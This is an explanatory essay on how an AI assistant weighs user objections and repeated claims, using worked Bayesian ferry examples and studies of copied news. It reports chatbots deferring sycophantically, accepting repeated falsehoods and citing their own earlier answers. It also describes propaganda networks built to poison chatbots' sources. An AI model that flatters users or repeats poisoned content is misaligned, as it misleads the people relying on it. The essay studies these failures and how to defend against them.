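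A user may also ask several chatbots a neutral question and paste only the reply that agrees with them. Suppose each chatbot says yes 80% of the time if the ferry takes bicycles and 20% of the time if it doesn't, and the user asks up to three, stopping at the first yes. If the chatbots' errors are independent, the user will get a yes to paste 99% of the time when the ferry takes bicycles and 49% of the time when it doesn't. A yes is then only about twice as likely when the ferry takes bicycles as when it doesn't, down from four times with a single chatbot. Shared errors help here, because if the three chatbots always gave the same answer, asking more of them would make no difference and a yes would still be four times as likely.

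*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tests for deference by comparing the judgements a model makes when it is and isn't given the user's view. A user can run a similar test by opening a new chat and asking the question again without hinting at an answer.

### A pasted answer, step by step

A user asks whether the 9 p.m. ferry takes bicycles. The assistant has no search tool in this conversation, so it answers from its training data that the ferry doesn't, and privately puts the chance that it's wrong at 20%. The user replies, "That's not what the other AI says", and pastes a paragraph. In it, the other AI first tells the user that they're absolutely right, then says bicycles are welcome on board and recommends arriving early. The paragraph contains no link or date.

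The assistant can infer a few things from this. The user has said where the paragraph came from, so there is no need to guess. The opening suggests that the user told the chatbot what they thought, and the lack of a link suggests that the chatbot answered from memory. How much the paragraph is worth depends mostly on how the user obtained it. The assistant might use these estimates:

| How the user got the answer | Chance of a yes if the ferry takes bicycles | Chance of a yes if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Assistant's new estimate |
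|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the answer to the chatbot | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Asked neutrally, and the chatbot answered from memory | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| Asked neutrally, and the chatbot found the company's current page | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% |

The 60% in the middle row is fairly low because the other chatbot was probably trained on the same old pages as the assistant, so it would often repeat those pages' answer even if the rules had changed.

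From the wording, the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the user suggested the answer and a 30% chance that they asked neutrally without a search. The chance of a yes is then 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 81% if the ferry takes bicycles, and 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 57% if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.4, which raises the assistant's estimate from 20% to 26%.

This change is too small to reverse the answer, but the table shows that one more fact could raise the estimate as high as 83%. So the assistant says that it still thinks the ferry doesn't take bicycles, that its information may be old, and that the other chatbot could be right if it checked a current page. It then asks, "Do you remember what you typed, and did it give you a link?"

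The user pastes the prompt they gave the chatbot, "Another AI says I can't take my bike on the 9 p.m. ferry but I'm pretty sure I can. Who's right?" The assistant's estimate drops to 23% because the user had given the chatbot both answers and revealed which one they preferred. The user also hadn't said where their belief came from, so the assistant asks whether they have taken a bike on this ferry before. They say they haven't, but a friend had mentioned that it was allowed.

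A page from the ferry company would be better evidence than a third chatbot's answer, so the assistant suggests that the user open a new chat with web search on and type only, "Does the 9 p.m. ferry take bicycles? Please link to the company's own page." The user reports another yes, this time with a link. The assistant can't open the link, so it asks the user to paste the paragraph about bicycles.

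According to the paragraph, the company has carried bicycles since April on every sailing except the last, at 9 p.m. The other chatbot had found the right page but missed the exception. The assistant tells the user that they can't take a bicycle on the 9 p.m. ferry but can take one on any earlier sailing, and that its own information was out of date.

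## When the objection repeats a viral claim

When many people would repeat a claim whether or not it's true, an assistant learns little from hearing one more person repeat it. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident that a ferry doesn't take bicycles, after taking into account a widely shared post that says it does. Suppose also that 25% of users would say the ferry takes bicycles if it were true, and 20% would say so if it were false. A user's objection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25. The odds that the assistant is right fall from 19 to 1 to about 15 to 1, so it should still be about 94% confident.

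The same objection would have been much stronger evidence before the post existed. Suppose 5.5% of users would then have objected if the ferry took bicycles, mostly because they had taken one aboard, and 0.5% would have objected by mistake if it didn't. An objection would have been 11 times as likely if the ferry took bicycles, and would have cut the assistant's confidence that it didn't to 63%. The post makes another 19.5% of users object in either case. Every passenger who would have objected before still does, but the assistant can't tell them from people who only read the post.

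A large number of objections doesn't solve this. Ten independent objections, each with a ratio of 1.25, would have a combined ratio of about 9, but the number of users who repeat a viral post depends mainly on how far it has spread, which the assistant rarely knows. If a quarter of users say the ferry takes bicycles, they may be right, or the post may have reached more people than the assistant thought.

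A viral claim keeps some weight if the people who passed it on were able to reject it, as Coady argued about rumours. Suppose the user belongs to a club whose members take this ferry every week. If they would pass on a true post 60% of the time and a false one only 15% of the time, they are four times as likely to pass on the post if it is true, and the assistant's confidence should fall from 95% to 83%.

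### How people judge repeated claims

A user who has seen a claim in five places may believe that five sources support it. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when several reports rely on the same source, with 240 online participants in each experiment. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles saying it would, each citing a different expert, and one saying it wouldn't. A second group read the same mix, except that the four positive articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

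Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve. Citing four different experts raised the average rating by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. Participants were fairly good at picking the cited experts from a list, so most had not overlooked the repetition.

The result barely changed when the texts were attributed to students, even though students couldn't have checked an expert's claims about tax policy. It also held when participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources are more believable than articles that share one. Among these people, four sources raised ratings by 20 points, and one repeated source raised them by 14. This 6-point difference was not statistically significant,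 but the comparison involved only about 80 people, so it could easily have missed a modest tendency to give the repeated source less weight.

People did much better when the articles concerned a bear at a local high school. Belief rose by 23 points when several students each reported a bear, but by only 4 when several articles cited one student. The ferry claim is more like the bear claim than the one about the economy, because anyone aboard can see whether the crew takes bicycles. Repeated posts about ferries may therefore mislead users less easily than repeated posts about taxes.

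The evidence for the illusion is mixed. An online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Yousif and colleagues' finding, reported by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, as a failure. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had used too few repetitions. They showed 132 people one mock social media post for genetically modified crops and one against, followed by nine more in favour, in batches of three. The first batch raised confidence whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. Later batches raised it only if the posts cited different experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar result. People who have seen a viral claim dozens of times may therefore discount the later repetitions, though probably not the first few.

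Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied the same mistake in a task with a correct answer. They asked participants to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container, using estimates from four computers. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, but saw the other three only after each had been averaged with A's. If A's estimate is 60 and the others are all 100, the participant sees 60, 80, 80 and 80, which average 75. Someone who notices that all four numbers include A's estimate can work back to the originals, which average 90.

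Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 is the correct calculation and 1 is simply averaging the four numbers. The median participant scored 0.68, which in this example means answering about 80. In a control group that saw the four estimates unmixed, the median was 0.05. Higher stakes only reduced the median from 0.68 to 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task it fell to 0.00. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and drawing attention to the overlap had large effects. So asking a user "Do you know who first reported this?" may help the user as well as the assistant.

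### Language models and copied news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much news is copied and whether language models treat the copies as separate sources. In a sample of 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019, a program that compares runs of five words linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so left out many copies.

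Among 150 linked pairs examined, the most common reason for the link was that both outlets had run the same news agency's story (52 pairs), followed by outlets with the same owner sharing content (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages, but removing such text left the overall figure at 18.9%. So when a user cites three newspapers to support an objection, all three may be relying on one reporter's work.

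Metales and colleagues then gave four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted with reports.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
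| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

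A model that counted sources correctly would give similar answers in the first two rows. Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small open-weight models, gave very different answers, and telling them that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, since three copies from one outlet never persuaded it. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

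Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to counting correctly when it had no note. With the note, it accepted no claims, even though a wire story is still one source and it had accepted 64% of claims backed by one report. It also rejected true claims about invented people when it saw the note. Some of this happened because the model had to choose between true and false. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the claims with a single report and for all of them with the note, a much smaller overreaction.

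An assistant facing an objection usually has an answer already, so the tests on well-known facts are closer to its situation. Three copies raised acceptance of false claims about such facts from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acceptance of legitimate updates also rose, from 5% to 20% for phi4 and from 6% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prior knowledge made the models harder to sway, but repetition didn't help them tell a false claim from a real change. All four models are small or have newer successors, so current assistants may do better.

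### Showing the model one report per source

If a model ignores a note about copying, removing the copies from its input may work better, but they are hard to recognise. The word-matching program caught 92% of reprints that had lost their opening line, agency credit and last few paragraphs. But when three language models each reworded 200 articles, the program caught none of the rewrites.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which counts a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 had added invented details to make them look independent. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. However, it caught just 17% of pairs in which journalists had drawn on the same source in the ordinary way, because journalists usually add details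 of their own. It would probably also work poorly on social media, since short posts contain few names or numbers to compare.

To measure how much this helps, researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles. Llama 3.2 and phi4 then judged each claim after seeing either every report of it or only the earliest report from each group of articles that the tests had linked as copies.

| False claims spread by | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
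|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |

The results in the first row look somewhat better than they should, because the word-matching program had itself found those chains of copies. The rewrites don't have this problem. One drawback was that phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, since repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well. In a separate simulation that included the Gemini models, showing one report per chain cut acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least, as expected, because it accepts almost any single report.

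Counting reports did badly. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths, because many true stories had only one or two reports. Counting chains worked better, but missing even a few copies could defeat it. If the program has an independent 8% chance of missing each copy and a liar publishes ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one looks like a second source. Neither counting chains nor showing one report per chain helped when two outlets agreed to publish the same lie without copying each other. Detecting such an agreement takes evidence from outside the articles, such as who owns the outlets.

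### How often chatbots repeat false news

The assistant may have picked up a viral falsehood itself, and so may any other chatbot the user consulted. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. Euronews (2025) gives individual rates of 10% for Claude, 40% for ChatGPT and 46% for Perplexity. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average above 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

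NewsGuard asks only about false claims, and some of its prompts imitate a person trying to spread them, so these figures don't mean that chatbots get a third of ordinary news questions wrong. NewsGuard tested voice assistants with neutral questions, questions that assumed the claim was true, and requests for a script presenting it as true. ChatGPT repeated the claims in 13 of 60 answers overall, but in half of its answers to the script requests. If each kind of prompt was used 20 times, the script requests account for 10 of those failures, which leaves 3 in 40 for the other two kinds, or about 8%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 5 in 40. An objecting user is more like someone whose question assumes the claim is true than someone who wants a script, so the lower rates are probably a better guide.

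Chatbots can keep repeating a false claim after a correction is published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors over five months of asking chatbots about content it was checking. When it asked again after publishing its articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and Grok still said an AI-generated video of a cost of living protest was real.

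Even reputable outlets can all repeat the same doubtful report. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false answers out of 330 in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit. One of the claims, about flights from China to Iran, had spread through established outlets, but the carrier denied it. A carrier has its own reasons to deny such a story, but it knows where its planes went, and a newspaper repeating another newspaper's report does not.

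### Websites made for chatbots to read

Some websites publish falsehoods mainly so that search engines and chatbots will find them. The Russian Pravda network publishes pro-Kremlin claims across many websites, and NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) describes the network as designed to infect AI models. Chatbots failed to counter its claims 24% of the time, including times when they declined to respond.

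Leaked plans suggest that others want to do the same. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe a network of sites resembling Wikipedia, along with news outlets and fake research centres. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. The agency also planned a reference site for Armenia with misleading material about local politicians. At least three sites of this kind went online before the hosting company blocked them. The plans do not prove that the network had any influence, and an agency selling its services has reason to exaggerate.

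The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and the remaining 52% refuted them.

The results were worse on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. GDI chose the subjects because reliable coverage was missing, so this is close to a worst case. If a user's objection repeats a claim from a network of such sites, an assistant can easily search for it, find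 a dozen pages that agree and conclude that the user was right, even though the same people wrote all of them.

### When the viral claim is true

An assistant that learns to distrust viral claims can wrongly reject true ones. When Full Fact retested chatbots, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, although he had been in office since January. A user who corrected it would have been correctly repeating something that millions of people had said. News like this spreads widely because it's important, and a model whose training ended too early won't have been trained on it, however well established it is.

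Suppose an assistant tells a user that a ferry allows electric bicycles, based on training data from last year. The user replies that everyone online is saying the company banned them on Monday. Even if hundreds of pages in the training data describe electric bicycles as allowed, their number is no reason to doubt the user, because none of them could mention a rule that began this week. The assistant should base its confidence on how often the company changes its rules, and might reasonably give a recent ban a 5% chance.

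Here the post is newer than the assistant's training, so it counts as new evidence, but only once. If such a post is four times as likely to appear when there is a ban as when there isn't, the assistant should raise its estimate from 5% to 17%.

The assistant then searches and finds twelve pages about the ban. Nine repeat one cyclist's post almost word for word, and the other three reword it without adding a name, a date or a quotation. All twelve pages relay the same post, so the estimate stays at 17%.

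None of the twelve pages links to the ferry company, so the assistant looks for a notice on the company's own site. It should check the web address, because anyone able to imitate Wikipedia could also imitate the company's site. Suppose there is a 90% chance of finding a notice if the ban is real, and a 1% chance of finding something that looks like one if it isn't. Finding a notice would raise the estimate from 17% to 95%, and finding none would lower it to 2%. The assistant could therefore settle the question either way by checking this one page, but not by reading any number of further posts.

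A missing notice is weaker evidence against the ban if the news is very recent. If the company supposedly announced the ban an hour ago and posts only 30% of its notices that quickly, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 13%. The assistant should then tell the user that it can't confirm the ban yet and suggest calling the company before travelling.

This time the notice is there, dated Monday, and it says electric bicycles are no longer allowed after a battery fire on board. The assistant tells the user they were right and links to the notice.

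## When the user read the same pages the assistant learned from

When an assistant says a ferry doesn't take bicycles and a user objects that it does, the user may be quoting a touring club's page that was in the assistant's training data. If training already gave that page its full weight, quoting it adds almost no new evidence.

Training may not give every page its full weight, though. An assistant learns from an enormous number of pages, has no list of them, and may retain little of one that appeared only once. When it reads a page again, it should multiply its odds by the page's full ratio divided by the ratio that training already applied. Suppose the page deserves a ratio of 4, but training multiplied the odds by only 2. Reading the page again should then multiply them by another 2, which takes the assistant from 20% to 33%. The assistant can't look up how far one page moved it, but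 if it can state what the page contains before opening it, training has probably already applied at least part of the page's weight.

### Adding readers of one page

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more than half the time and the votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all watch the same trial. In a 2002 draft, they imagine the wind carrying an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, where it could mislead every juror, however many there are.

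In their model, the truth produces one body of evidence, and the evidence produces the votes. It makes three assumptions:

- The truth affects the votes only through the evidence.
- Each juror is more likely than not to vote as an ideal reader of the evidence would.
- Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' votes are independent of each other.

As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach the same verdict as an ideal reader of the evidence. But even an ideal reader is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

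Suppose a web page points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each reader interprets it correctly 80% of the time. Each reader is then right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The second term is the chance that a reader misinterprets a misleading page and is right by luck. The last column shows how often a majority would be right if each reader were still right 74% of the time but had separate evidence.

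| Readers | Majority interprets the page correctly | Majority is right, one shared page | Majority is right, separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 83% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The same kind of limit applied in the earlier example of the painful wrist, where the patient's relatives could establish only what the doctor wrote in the letter. Dietrich and List use similar reasoning to show that even an unlimited number of jurors may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

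More readers help with interpretation. The draft suggests that a juror might match the ideal verdict 95% of the time when the evidence is plain and 55% when it is ambiguous. A second reader can therefore teach an assistant little about "No bicycles" but more about "Cycles carried at the master's discretion". If a page is so badly worded that most people misread it, the second assumption fails, and adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

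### Why two readers of one page disagree

If a user and an assistant have read the same page, they should usually agree about what it contains. When they don't, something must differ between them, and the right response depends on that difference.

The page may have changed since the assistant's training. The assistant should open the current version or, if it can't, ask the user for the relevant sentence and any date near it. A changed page is new evidence, even though the assistant learned from an earlier version.

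The assistant may also misremember the page, for example by merging it with a similar page about another ferry. Opening the page corrects this too, but only an archived copy from before the training cutoff can show whether the assistant misremembered the page or the page was edited later. Until it has seen the text, the assistant should say that it is recalling the page rather than quoting it.

If the user misread the page, the sentence they quote may not be enough to reveal the mistake. "Bicycles travel free" could come from a section about a different route, so the assistant should ask for the heading and the surrounding lines.

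The user or the assistant may also have used another source. A user who has also talked to the crew should say so, so that the assistant can weigh the crew's answer separately. If the assistant has read five newer pages that contradict the club's page, it has already counted the club's page and found it outweighed, so it should tell the user which other sources it relied on and check that they are still current.

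How likely the user is to be right depends heavily on how they read the page. As rough numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the page's answer has changed since training, a 15% chance that the assistant misremembers it, and a 5% chance that a user with the page open misreads it. If these are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the user is right about the current page in 84% of disagreements. If the user only skimmed the page and had a 30% chance of misreading it, that falls to 40%. The assistant should therefore readily accept a correction about a page's wording from someone who is looking at it, although the page may be wrong about the ferry.

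### Judging a quoted passage

When a user quotes a passage, the assistant can examine the passage instead of estimating how reliable the user is. An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to have good reasons for what they believe. Once someone has those reasons and can assess them fully, learning that an expert accepts them adds almost nothing:

P(claim, given the reasons and the expert's belief) = P(claim, given the reasons).

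In probability terms, the reasons screen off the expert's authority, which means that once the reasons are known, the authority adds no further evidence. The jury model has the same structure, because the truth affects the votes only through the evidence.

Suppose a user quotes a passage calculating that a ferry leaving at 9:10 for a 40-minute crossing arrives at 9:50. The assistant can check the sum, so it doesn't matter who wrote the passage or how many websites have reprinted the calculation.

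The passage gives no reasons the assistant can check for its claim that the crossing takes 40 minutes, so the claim's weight depends on who wrote it and how they knew. A ferry company's statement of its own bicycle rules carries weight because the company makes the rules. The user's credentials hardly matter once the assistant has confirmed that the quotation is genuine, but the publisher's still do.

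Authority also keeps some weight when the assistant can examine the argument itself. The assistant may not understand a technical argument well enough to find its flaw, and an expert may know of counterevidence that the passage omits. Some steps call for judgement that takes years to acquire. A marine engineer's endorsement of a quoted argument about whether a hull is safe should therefore count for something, even if the assistant has read every line of the argument.

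### Mistakes the model already finds plausible

A false answer is more persuasive to a language model if the model was already inclined to give it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this in more than ten million trials with 12 open-weight models. For the main test, they had nine of the models answer arithmetic problems many times without help and recorded each model's most common wrong answer. They then gave the model either that answer or a comparable wrong one it had not produced, and said the answer came from a user or a tool such as a calculator.

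Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the comparable mistakes 6% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own mistakes 99% of the time and the comparable mistakes 63% to 66% of the time. All nine models accepted their own mistakes more often, though the gap was only 6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly everything.

Part of this is reasonable, since anyone who half-believes an answer should believe it more when another source gives it. Measured in log-odds, the models kept only 20% to 65% of their initial preference between two answers, whereas under Bayes' rule they would have kept all of it.

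How much weight an answer deserves also depends on how often the source gives that answer by mistake. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers, it gives each of them 0.2% of the time, so it is 0.8 ÷ 0.002 = 400 times as likely to give an answer when that answer is right as when a particular rival is right. If half of its mistakes are this same answer, the ratio is only 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. A user who repeats a popular misconception therefore provides much weaker evidence than an equally reliable user who gives an unusual answer.

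If a user and a model learned from the same pages, the user's mistaken objections would probably match mistakes the model is prone to make. This is an inference, because Kawada and Kellis took the mistakes in their study from the models' own answers and not from web pages. A wrong date on a page becomes more plausible to a model trained on that page, and people who read the page learn the same date. If the model gives the right date and one of those readers objects, the objection contains the wrong answer that the model is most likely to accept.

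Checking the user's answer may not prevent this. In another test, Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Most models rejected nearly all of these solutions when asked only to check them, but when asked to solve the puzzles, the 12 models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Longer reasoning helped one model on science problems: Gemma-4-31B accepted 45% of wrong answers in its shortest responses and 21% in its longest. These are fairly small models, and leading assistants may do better, but an assistant that finds a fault in a quoted passage should still make sure its final answer takes that fault into account.

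### When shared knowledge makes advice harmful

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI that has some of the same information. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's pieces of information that the person already has.

A medical example shows how much overlapping evidence matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them puts the chance of disease at 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI only summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already read, its flag adds almost no evidence, and the doctor's estimate should stay near 6.5%.

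The model can be turned round so that the assistant receives advice from a user. Let p, a and u be the precision of the assistant's starting estimate, its own information and the user's information. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a larger number means better information. Let λ be the share of the user's information that the assistant already has. If the assistant treats the user as independent, its average squared error is

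1 ÷ T + 2λu ÷ T², where T = p + a + u.

With p = 1, a = 1 and u = 0.5, ignoring the user gives an error of 0.50. Listening to the user as though there were no overlap reduces the error to 0.44 if the overlap is actually 25%, but raises it to 0.52 if the overlap is 75%. An assistant that allowed for the 75% overlap would reduce the error to 0.49, so the user's objection still helps, but only slightly.

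In general, advice that the recipient treats as independent can do harm only when more than half of it is shared. Even then, it helps if the adviser knows enough, that is, if u exceeds (p + a)(2λ − 1). This result is theoretical, and an assistant can rarely measure the overlap, but it suggests that discounting matters most when a user knows a little and learned nearly all of it from public web pages.

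Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI models improve, provided they draw on the same pool of sources, because new and redundant information grow together. That no longer holds when the assistant is weighing the user's objection. The more of the web an assistant has read, the larger the share of a user's reading it already has. Objections based only on reading should therefore lose weight as training data grows, while a passenger's observation from this morning keeps its full weight.

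### Pages that lead back to a chatbot

A page that seems to support a claim independently sometimes got the claim from a chatbot. The web comic *xkcd* gave the name "citogenesis" to an older form of this circular sourcing, in which an unsupported statement on Wikipedia gets into print and an editor then cites the printed version as proof.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, documented a chatbot citing its own earlier conversations. They collected nearly 884,000 articles from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and found 1,050 citations to conversations that users had held with Grok and shared publicly. For example, the article on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt cited one such conversation when describing how a food contamination scandal had affected public trust. In that conversation, someone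 had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok had ended its reply by calling some of the material speculative. The claim may well be true, but Grok's earlier answer is not independent support for it.

Other chatbots use Grokipedia too. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* in which GPT-5.2 cited it on subjects including Iran. According to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok now submits more than three-quarters of the suggested edits and also decides which to accept. It accepts only about two-thirds of its own suggestions, but it may still miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them.

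A user might also cite Grokipedia and Wikipedia as two sources that agree. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copied. Both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", the kind of shared error that reveals copying. Such articles count as one source, just as two newspapers do when they print the same agency's story.

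Peer-reviewed papers can be part of a similar chain. In 2024 a team led by University of Gothenburg researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published two blog posts and two fake studies whose lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Futurism reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real within weeks, and that peer-reviewed articles later cited the fake studies. A user could now cite a journal article, a chatbot and a preprint as evidence for bixonimania, and all three would lead back to the same hoax.

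To detect a circle, the assistant can follow the citations back to see whether they reach an observation or an original document. If they end at a chatbot's unsourced answer, the pages in the chain add no evidence beyond that answer. Dates also help, because only a page published after a chatbot first made the claim could have copied it.

### An article edited after training

A user asks when a ferry route opened. The assistant answers 1931, which it remembers from an encyclopedia article, and it is 85% confident. The user objects that the same article gives 1928. Suppose these are the only possible years.

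The assistant asks for the sentence and its footnote. Having read the article itself doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't know which version the user is reading. The user pastes "The service opened in 1928", with a reference to a travel blog, so the user probably didn't misread the article.

The assistant then opens the article's edit history. The sentence gave 1931 until May, two months after the training data ended. An editor then changed the year and added the blog as a source. The assistant and the user are each right about what their version of the article said.

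Editors often correct real mistakes, so the change is evidence for the new date. If such an edit is four times as likely when the new date is right as when it is wrong, the chance that the route opened in 1928 rises from 15% to 41%. That estimate assumes an edit with a typical source, so the assistant opens the blog. The post credits its history of the route to a chatbot and contains no links. A chatbot with no source could easily have produced either year, so the edit is about equally likely whether the new date is right or wrong, and the chance of 1928 returns to about 15%.

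The article cited a local newspaper until the May edit removed the citation. The assistant finds a scan of the issue, dated June 1931. A report of a first crossing could refer to a new ship on an existing route, so the assistant reads the whole story. The reporter wrote that no passenger boat had linked the two harbours before.

The assistant tells the user that they quoted the article accurately and that an editor changed the date in May. It explains that the new date comes from a chatbot's unsourced answer, while a newspaper reported the opening in 1931. It links to the scan and suggests posting it on the article's discussion page so an editor can restore the date.

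## Testing whether a model weighs sources and repetition correctly

Researchers can test how a model weighs an objection by keeping the claim the same and changing the source they attribute it to. A model that weighs sources correctly should shift its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and shouldn't shift it again when the same source is repeated. Most models respond at least roughly to a source's apparent reliability, but many also respond to repetition.

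### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models could already answer correctly. They added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that a separate model had picked as the most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, someone the user had asked, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

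Experts and reference works swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. The tool was among the most persuasive sources, and for most models a user's report of what the tool had returned was nearly as convincing. Trusting such reports is reasonable if users are honest about the results, but it also lets a user make a claim more persuasive just by saying a tool returned it.

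A model can weigh a source correctly and still follow it to a wrong answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives the right one a 95% chance and the source's choice 2%. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, the model should raise the source's choice to about 62% and switch to it. If half of the source's errors fall on this one tempting option, the model should raise it only to about 27% and keep its original answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether it turned out to be right.

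Their test can't show whether the models accounted for the sources' independence. It included sentences such as "Multiple independent sources agree" but no matching sentence about several sources that had all copied one report, so the models may have responded only to the number of sources.

Opus 5 rarely followed either users or credible sources, while Sonnet 5 usually followed both. Within individual models, instructions not to defer to the user also made the model less likely to follow credible sources, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

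Shapira and colleagues looked for a cause inside two small open-weight models. In each, they switched off 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), choosing ones that supported sycophancy. The models then yielded less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights that supported following reliable sources, about a third matched the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to rely on some of the same weights, but not all.

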